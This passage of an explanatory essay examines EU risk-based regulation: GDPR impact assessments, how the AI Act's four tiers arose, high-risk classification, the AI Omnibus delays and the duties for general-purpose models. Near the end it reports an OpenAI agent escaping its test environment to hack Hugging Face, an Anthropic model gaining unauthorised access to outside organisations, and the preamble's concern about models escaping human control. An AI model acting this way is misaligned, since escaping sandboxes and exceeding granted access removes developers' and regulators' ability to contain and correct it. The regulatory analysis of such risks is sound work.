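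Raphaël Gellert, another legal scholar, thinks the contrast between rights and risk is exaggerated, because data protection law has always weighed competing interests. Since 1995 a company has been able to use a person's data without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless that person's interests outweigh it. Gellert argues that the risk in an impact assessment is largely the risk of breaking the data protection rules, because the less a company complies, the more it harms its customers' rights.

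Both arguments fit some duties better than others. It makes sense to talk about risk in security, because a hacker may or may not attack. But if a simple alarm would work as well as sending the bus cameras' scores to the depot, sending them is unlawful from the first day, however unlikely it is that anyone loses a job over them. The violation is certain, so a low likelihood of harm can't excuse it. In a related 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR entitles people to compensation only if they suffered some damage, though it need not be serious. Someone's right can therefore be violated without any measurable harm, and a grid of threats and harms is badly suited to recording that.

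### What happens in practice

A company has reasons to find its own plans safe, because if it finds a high remaining risk, it must consult the authority before going ahead and may face a ban. The company usually knows its systems better than any official, as DIGITALEUROPE said, but it need not publish the assessment, and the authority may never ask for it.

The same secrecy makes the system hard to evaluate. DIGITALEUROPE claimed in 2013 that organisations were already making tens, hundreds or even thousands of assessments a year, depending on their size. It was arguing that the law should not prescribe assessments, so it may have overstated the number. Most public evidence comes from assessments that failed or that governments chose to release, and these may not be typical.

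Some failures to assess impact properly have been basic. Britain launched its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme in May 2020 without an impact assessment for the whole programme, and admitted this after the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, threatened to sue. In Skellefteå in Sweden, a school used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for three weeks. Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) in 2019. It found the assessment inadequate and said the school should have consulted the authority first.

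Even judges can disagree about whether an assessment is good enough. South Wales Police wrote one for cameras that scan faces in the street, under a similar British rule for police forces. The High Court accepted it in 2019, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2020 because the police had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy.

The Dutch government had more success with an assessment of Microsoft Office, which it commissioned for its own staff and published in 2018. The investigators found that Microsoft was collecting large amounts of data on how individual employees used the programs, without documenting this publicly. Microsoft then changed its software and its contract. The Dutch state was an important customer and had no reason to hide the findings, whereas a company assessing its own product usually has one.

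Industry has not got everything it wanted from the authorities either. Hunton Andrews Kurth reports that CIPL submitted a paper on risk while the authorities were preparing their guidelines, and commented on the draft. CIPL (2020) was still complaining that some authorities had not fully accepted the risk-based approach.

### From the firm's judgement to the legislator's

Pietro Dunn and Giovanni De Gregorio compare the GDPR with two later EU laws, using the drafts of those laws as they stood in 2022. They call the GDPR "bottom-up", because the company assesses the risk and chooses the safeguards. They call the AI Act "top-down", because legislators assign systems to risk tiers and leave companies little discretion. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, between the two.

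The Digital Services Act divides services into four nested groups, largely by type and size. Every intermediary, such as an internet provider, has a few duties. Companies that store users' content have more, online platforms have more still, and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the most. These largest platforms must themselves assess the dangers of their services, such as the spread of illegal goods or damage to elections, and choose how to reduce them. An outside auditor and the Commission check the results. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products using general industry information rather than details of its own marketplace.

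A recruitment website that ranks applicants with AI could fall under all three laws. Under the GDPR, the company running it would assess the dangers to applicants itself. Under the Digital Services Act, it would owe a risk assessment only if the site were large enough. Legislators put recruitment on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company's own opinion of the danger counts for much less under that law.

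Dunn and De Gregorio argue that the three laws share one aim, a proportionate balance between protecting people and letting the market grow. That is true of much other EU law too, because proportionality is one of its general principles. Their scale is more useful, though the laws differ on it only by degree. The GDPR fixes some categories itself, including three cases that always need an assessment, and the AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems manage risks themselves. EU lawmakers had also fixed categories before the GDPR, when they sorted medical devices into classes in 1993, and the AI Act took its structure from that kind of law. So the shift from firms to legislators seems to come more from product law entering digital policy than from data protection law maturing. Critics soon campaigned for AI rules based on rights rather than risk.

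Companies may also have kept more freedom than "top-down" suggests. *The "Governance Turn" in EU Digital Policy* (Stockreiter, 2025) examines the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, drawing on 16 interviews with Commission officials, experts and campaigners. It concludes that both laws leave technology companies significant freedom, partly because companies still assess themselves and private bodies write the technical standards.

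## How did the European Union arrive at four risk tiers for AI?

In April 2018 the European Commission published its first strategy on artificial intelligence. It promised more investment, help for workers whose jobs would change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework, but it did not sort AI systems by risk. The European Parliament and national leaders had asked for a common approach the year before, and nobody had yet decided whether that meant a new law. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023) traces how the Commission moved from this strategy to a draft law with four tiers in three years. The Commission drew on an ethics panel, a public consultation and existing EU product laws.

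### From ethics guidelines to a pyramid

The Commission gave the ethical questions to a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and campaign groups. In April 2019 the group published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency. The guidelines were voluntary and applied equally to a spam filter and a program that decides asylum claims. Most governments that acted on AI stopped at this kind of guidance, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU went on to adopt binding rules. Several of the seven requirements later became legal duties under nearly the same names.

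The same group introduced a risk-based approach two months later, in its recommendations on policy and investment. It advised lawmakers to distinguish classes of risk and to respond more strongly where harm was more likely or more serious. For "unacceptable" risks, it recommended precaution instead. It did not settle how many classes there should be or which systems belonged in them.

In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, a panel of advisers to the German government, proposed five risk levels. Its "criticality pyramid" ranked systems by how likely and how severe the harm from them would be. The lowest level covered software like that in a drinks machine, which might keep a customer's coins but needs no special rules. Operators of second-level systems would have duties such as publishing a risk assessment, and officials could check on them afterwards. Third-level systems might need an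 authority's approval before anyone used them. Supervisors could also monitor fourth-level systems through a live connection. The fifth level was for systems that governments should ban, wholly or partly. The panel wanted an EU regulation based on this scheme for all algorithmic systems, whether or not they counted as AI.

### Sector and use

Ursula von der Leyen, who became the Commission's president in December 2019, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document for consultation. It mentioned the German pyramid, but as an example of member states starting to pursue their own approaches.

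The White Paper had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. A system would be high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks are to be expected, such as health care, transport or energy, and used there in a way that makes significant risks likely. A program that books hospital appointments is in a risky sector, but it would not be high-risk because a fault in it would not normally endanger anybody.

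The test left a gap because some uses are dangerous in any sector, so the Commission added exceptions. Recruitment software would always be high-risk, as would remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The Commission made no such exception for programs that refused people loans, and banking was not among the sectors the White Paper named. Companies outside the high-risk category could volunteer for a quality label.

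In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed its own version, with a list of high-risk sectors and a list of high-risk uses. The uses included lending, marking students' work and autonomous military systems.

### What 1,216 respondents said

The Commission consulted the public on the White Paper between February and June 2020. It asked 60 questions and received 1,216 responses from 49 countries. Grozdanovski and De Cooman compared the answers on regulation with the law the Commission later proposed.

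| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Does AI need new law? | 38% said yes, 29% said existing law might apply but could have gaps, 3% said existing law was enough |
| Should compulsory rules cover only high-risk systems? | 38% said yes, 27% said no, 18% had another opinion |
| Do you agree with the White Paper's definition of high risk? | 22% agreed, 5% disagreed, 63% gave no answer |

In the last question, the Commission asked respondents to accept or reject a definition, but not to propose their own. Grozdanovski and De Cooman suspect that officials already had their approach and wanted confirmation. Respondents who took a side favoured the definition by nearly five to one, but most skipped the question, so it is hard to conclude much from the result.

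Many respondents also wrote comments, which disagreed with the White Paper on two points. They thought that two categories were too crude, and the Commission took this advice. They also wanted separate rules for each sector, but the Commission proposed one "horizontal" law across the whole economy. Lethal autonomous weapons were among the uses that worried respondents most, but the draft law excluded military AI.

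Grozdanovski and De Cooman describe a consensus about sector rules, but they do not count the comments, and they could not obtain more than 450 position papers that respondents had attached. Respondents were also self-selected. Belgium supplied 13 per cent of the responses, more than France or Spain, probably because so many lobby groups have offices in Brussels. A Commission official could reasonably treat the responses as arguments to consider rather than as votes.

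Grozdanovski and De Cooman's larger complaint is that facts played a small part in the design. Chemical regulators had imperfect tests on rats, but the AI proposal was mostly about violations of rights, which are hard to measure. As far as they know, the Commission did not rely on any thorough scientific study that showed, for example, a high risk of unfair bias in software that assesses students. The Commission did cite an external study, a literature review, expert webinars and a list of 132 uses of AI, but they could not see the study or attend the webinars, so they cannot say how good that evidence was. In Knight's terms, the drafters were mostly dealing with uncertainty. They had no records of how often hiring software turns away the wrong people, and they chose the high-risk uses by judging how much a mistake would matter to the person affected.

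### Five options

The impact assessment that accompanied the draft law compared five options. Under the first, a voluntary label, the maker of a CV-screening tool could have chosen not to take part. Under the second, sector-by-sector laws, the company would have had duties only once a law covered hiring. The third, a single law for high-risk systems in all sectors, would have covered it from the start. The fourth added voluntary codes of conduct for everyone else, and the fifth would have put the compulsory duties on all AI, including spam filters.

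The Commission chose the fourth, which it called "option 3+". It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4 per cent of the price, plus up to €7,500 for checking compliance. Only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, so most makers would pay almost nothing. The Commission rejected the sectoral option, which respondents seemed to prefer, because it thought separate laws would leave gaps and might contradict each other. Its internal quality-control panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the first version of the assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and passed a revised one in March 2021.

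The Commission published the draft law that April. It replaced the test of sector and use with a ban on a few practices, a high-risk category that systems could fall into in two ways, some transparency duties, and codes of conduct for the rest. The result looks like the German pyramid with its third and fourth levels, official approval and live supervision, merged into a single high-risk tier. Most providers of listed systems in that tier check their own compliance.

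The number four is partly a matter of presentation. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025) lists three kinds of risk in the proposal: unacceptable, high and limited. The tiers also overlap, because the transparency duties can apply to a high-risk system. Still, "four tiers" has become the common description, and it is a fair summary of the law.

### The tiers in the final law

Parliament and the Council negotiated for three years before the draft became the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They lengthened the list of bans, added exemptions and wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which did not fit the tiers.

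The practices listed in Article 5 have been illegal since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm. The article also bans using AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, for building databases of faces by scraping the internet, and for predicting from personality alone that somebody will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as the search for a kidnapped child. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

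A system can enter the high-risk tier through product law if it is a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. A program that reads brain scans to guide treatment is at least a Class IIa medical device, which a notified body must check, so it is also a high-risk AI system. In a lift, AI that stops the doors from closing on people would count as a safety component, but AI that only works out where the lift should wait between calls would not, unless its failure could hurt somebody.

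The other way in is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or gas |
| Education and training | Deciding who gets a university place |
| Employment | Filtering job applications |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
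| Law enforcement | Judging whether evidence is reliable |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Helping to examine visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and interpret the law |

Most AI in these areas is not high-risk, because Annex III names particular uses and the list is exhaustive. The Commission can add uses at least as dangerous as those listed, but only within the eight areas, and adding a ninth area would require a new law. So although the Act applies across sectors, much of its content is sector-specific, and the Commission departed from the consultation less in substance than in form.

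The 2021 proposal made every listed use high-risk. Companies objected that this would catch trivial software, and the final law has an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim it if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group the child would join.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a report.
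- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher, without replacing the human judgement.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, would have dropped the registration, which is the main way outsiders learn that a company has exempted itself. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the form. The exemption is not available to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or reliability.

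Under the transparency duties in Article 50, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Companies whose software generates pictures, sound or text must mark its output in a form that computers can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The only special duty for everything else, from spam filters to opponents in video games, is a mild one to train staff, which also applies to the other tiers. Makers of these systems may sign up to codes of conduct.

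### Classifying a CV tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each applicant a score out of 100. The recruiter sees the 20 highest-scoring CVs first and can open the others.

The rules apply only if the tool is an AI system. A program that has learned from past hiring which CVs tend to succeed is one, but a filter that follows a human-written rule to discard every CV without a driving licence probably is not. The next test is whether the use is prohibited. Scoring CVs is legal, but if the company added a feature that judges nervousness from a video interview, it would be inferring emotions in the workplace, and no safeguard could make that lawful.

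The tool is not part of a regulated product, but it is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a human recruiter make the final decision does not change the classification, which depends on what the tool is for. The exemption does not apply because scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling.

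The Commission's draft gives dozens of neighbouring examples, and small differences in them change the result.

| Software | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Searches job sites for people who match a recruiter's criteria and makes a shortlist | High-risk |
| Files incoming CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
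| Writes a job description from qualifications that a person chose | Exempt |
| Chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who uses it privately | Outside the list |
| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers for an employment agency | High-risk |

Two programs that rank vacancies in the same way could fall into different tiers because one belongs to a jobseeker and the other to an agency. That makes sense if the concern is the power of the agency, which may send its own suggestions to hundreds of people who have little choice. The distinction between a searchable database and a shortlist is harder to defend, because a recruiter who searches the database for "nurse, five years' experience" will get something very like a shortlist.

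The drafters did foresee one workaround, in which a company splits its tool into a harmless filing module and a harmless sorting module to exempt both. This does not work because the Commission would assess modules that jointly shape a decision as one system.

### What the CV tool's makers and users must do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, train the tool on suitable data, and write technical documentation that an inspector could follow. The tool must keep logs, be accurate enough for its purpose, and allow a person to understand and overrule it.

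Suppose a test employer receives 300 applications, 200 from men and 100 from women, and the tool puts 16 men and 4 women in the top 20. It has picked 8 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women. The provider must look for this sort of bias in its data and take steps to reduce it. It may even use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, to check for other biases, if no other data would do and it deletes the data afterwards. But the AI Act does not say how large a difference in selection rates makes the tool too biased to sell. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. British nuclear operators, by contrast, had HSE's published figures to work from. A rejected applicant can still use anti-discrimination law, whatever the provider concluded.

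The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body. The provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, registers the tool in the EU database and can start selling it. It must then monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

The employer is a deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses a system in their work. It must follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the tool and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool, and rejected applicants can ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision. Public bodies, unlike ordinary private employers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of the systems in Annex III. A private employer will still nearly always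 need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking the high-risk rules.

None of these duties yet applies to the tool.

### The AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it came into force on 27 July.

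| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, unchanged for others |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |

The usual explanation, that the harmonised standards were not ready, is true. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by spring 2025, and providers were facing duties such as "appropriate" accuracy with no agreed way of meeting them. But the preamble of the AI Omnibus also lists late guidance and governments' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities as causes. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but did not publish the draft with the CV examples until May. It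 had first suggested starting the high-risk rules when standards and guidance were available, with the dates in the table as a final deadline. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for but which apply even if the standards are not ready.

The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules do not cover those already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

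Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the maker of a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a person comes near would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the Act's high-risk requirements. The AI Omnibus removes most of the high-risk requirements for machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission must identify by August 2027 where existing law already gives the same protection, and can then stop applying the overlapping parts of the AI Act. This is a step towards the sector rules that respondents had asked for in 2020.

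The AI Omnibus also bans AI that creates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that creates child sexual abuse material. The preamble mentions the spread of "nudification" apps. Unlike most of the Act, these bans can apply to a provider that never intended its product for the banned use. A provider breaks them if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without significant modification, and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A company with an ordinary image generator therefore has to consider what its customers could make it do, which a regulator could not learn from the product's intended purpose.

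## How were general-purpose AI models fitted into a law built on intended uses?

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose. It had no rule for a model without a single intended purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had by then been available for ten months and could write essays, translate and produce simple computer code.

If the draft had become law, a small firm that built a loan-scoring program on GPT-3 would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to show that the training data were suitable, though it had never seen them. OpenAI had the data but would probably have had no obligations, because a model with no declared use fell into the lowest tier. Negotiators first argued about how to divide the compliance work between two such companies, and later about whether some models were dangerous enough to need their own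 rules, regardless of what anyone built with them.

### From no duties to two tiers

The member states made the first attempt in November 2021, when Slovenia was chairing their talks in the Council. Under their text, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the seller under the Act. Whoever put the system to a regulated use would become the provider and take on all of a provider's obligations.

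France took over the chair in 2022 and moved the other way. Under the position that ministers adopted that December, a general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A seller could avoid most of this burden by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

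Ministers adopted that position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-3 came out before the Commission's proposal, although Stockreiter traces the later rules to its release and that of its successor, GPT-4. ChatGPT made more people care about these models, reaching an estimated 100 million users within two months.

The European Parliament adopted its own text in June 2023, with duties for developers of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Before release, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, check its data for bias and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied before anyone had chosen a use for the model, which was a departure from the 2021 design.

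In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI because the risks lay in how people used it. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish fact sheets about their models and face no penalties at first. The interests of companies in the three countries also influenced their position.

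Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023, after three days of talks. They kept binding duties, as Parliament wanted, but made them light for most models and heavier for the most capable. They also kept the idea of a code, but as a way for companies to show that they had met their legal duties. The German law professor Martin Ebers complains that they stitched the rules together at the last minute with a "hot needle", a German expression for hasty work (Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

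### What every model provider owes

The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers any model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. That definition is loose, so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 with a working test. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the test covers models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication) to train. The guidelines exclude models that exceed this figure but do one narrow job, such as forecasting the weather.

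Under Article 53, the provider of any general-purpose model has four main duties:

- It keeps technical documentation, including the training process, test results and energy use, and gives it to the authorities if they ask.
- It gives firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

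The first two do not apply to a model that anyone may freely download, use and change, unless the model carries systemic risk. No provider needs approval before releasing a model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifying somebody else's model does not automatically make a company its provider, so a company that adapts one does not usually take on these duties. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company would have to use more than 10^25 operations to modify it. Ordinary customisation uses a tiny fraction of that.

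### The class with systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

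Officials could not easily apply that definition to a model that did not yet exist, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a hundred times the Commission's figure for counting a model as general-purpose. A company using 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

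A company knows roughly how much computation it has booked, so it can tell in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold. It must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

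- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how far the model can act on its own and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

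The last two measure popularity, so a middling model in every office could qualify without being especially powerful.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. As with the GDPR's impact assessments, the company is the first to judge its own product. The Act mentions outside testing, but only "as appropriate".

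### One model and two products

A developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, sells access to it, and offers its own general chat assistant. A travel firm uses the model to build a chatbot that answers questions about bookings. A software firm sets up the chat assistant to score loan applicants and sells the result to banks.

| Company | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Article 53 duties and the Article 55 duties |
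| Travel firm | Provider of a chatbot outside the high-risk tier | Make sure customers know they are talking to a machine |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk AI system | From December 2027, all the high-risk requirements, including risk management, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Bank | Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Oversee the system, keep its logs, tell applicants about it and assess the effect on their fundamental rights |

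The software firm becomes the provider under Article 25, which gives that role to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. The developer never intended its assistant to judge borrowers, so it is no longer the provider of that version, but it keeps its duties for the underlying model.

Suppose the scoring tool gives women lower scores than men with the same finances. The software firm must look for this bias and deal with it, but it cannot retrain the model. Article 53 entitles the firm to documentation from the model's developer, which must include the type and origin of the training data. Methods for detecting bias are required only in the longer file that the developer keeps for the authorities.

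The AI Omnibus tried to narrow this gap in July 2026. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system fails, and to allow technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement has a narrower effect than the sentence in the manual from 2022, because it no longer frees the developer from the rules for models, but it could still leave the software firm responsible for a tool it cannot properly inspect.

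Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and help the provider will get. Suppliers of free, openly licensed components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. A small firm that downloads a free model would probably struggle to get the developer to sign such an agreement.

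*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real supply chains as far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. One company may adapt a model, another host it and a third connect it to a database. A bank employee who pastes an applicant's details into a general chatbot and asks for a score may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose without writing any code, which could make the bank a provider.

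Who builds a system also affects who supervises it. Since the AI Omnibus, the AI Office alone has supervised systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the example, it would supervise the chat assistant, while national authorities would supervise the travel chatbot and the loan tool.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, but the Act left the method to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and opened the process to about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10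 July, ten weeks late.

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. A much longer chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and commits them to decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, while one that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, but no such standard existed for these models.

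About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the time the duties began on 2 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers did not sign either, but non-signatories still had to comply with the Act.

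### The first year of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission could not investigate companies, order changes or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus delayed much else but did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

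The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

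The background was a series of incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent information requests to both companies. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

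Legal experts quoted by Euronews disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, so an unreleased model could break out of a test without its developer violating Article 55. But once a model is on the market, Article 55 covers risks from its development.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, but it would do little about one that thousands of people had already downloaded. This is one reason the Act's preamble stresses early notice of models that a company plans to release openly.

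### Ebers's objection

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but thinks the rules for general-purpose models contradict it. The probability and severity of a harm depend on how people use a model, and a developer whose model can go into thousands of products cannot foresee every use. He thinks the developer therefore cannot assess the concrete risks.

He adds that "systemic risk" differs in kind from the risk in the rest of the Act. It concerns effects on the market or on society as a whole, so nobody can quantify it in the same way. He also argues that by singling out models for their power, the Act regulates a technology when it should regulate applications. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in 2023.

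Ebers accepts that firms building on a model need good documentation, but he thinks the Act asks for too much of it. He argues that a copyright policy, for instance, has nothing to do with health, safety or fundamental rights, and that a developer can't test for bias in general because bias depends on the setting. Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported the research, but his argument is still a serious one. The loan example supports part of it, because whether the model is biased against women borrowers only becomes a clear question once somebody uses it to score loans.

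Regulating by intended use works less well for harms that arise before anyone has chosen a use. The Act's preamble mentions models that lower the barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, make copies of themselves, or escape human control. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not buy a product declared for that purpose, so a list of declared uses will not cover the sale. A thief who steals the model bypasses every product built on it. In the Hugging Face case, the agent did its damage during a test, when there was no customer or product, so only the developer could have prevented it.

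Much like Ebers, Wang and Barocas (2025) think regulators should normally target uses. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, they argue that rules for whole models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Stories for children, legal drafting and computer code raise different problems and share little beyond technical properties of the model, such as its size. But they allow an exception when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They give nuclear safety as an example and count catastrophic harm from AI as a possible case. The exception fits the weapons and loss-of-control risks in the preamble, but it fits the entries on discrimination and disinformation poorly, since those risks depend heavily on who uses the model and for what.

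Ebers is right that nobody can calculate the probability of most systemic risks, but the same is true of many uses listed in Annex III. Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that the Commission chose those uses without thorough evidence of how often they cause harm. The lack of probability estimates therefore doesn't distinguish the rules for models from the rest of the Act.

The AI Act's systemic-risk class treats a powerful general-purpose model as a hazard in itself, much as REACH, the EU's chemicals law, lets officials list a chemical for its properties alone. This contradicts the principle of regulating by use, which the rest of the Act mostly follows, but it fits the wider tradition of risk regulation, in which officials have often started from the hazard. It also has the usual weakness of a hazard trigger, since a model falls into the same class whether it is well guarded or carelessly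 released.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The rules rely mostly on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Ebers objects that risk also depends on a model's design, training and use, and that some models below the threshold are as capable and as risky as larger ones. He also says that France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups below it.

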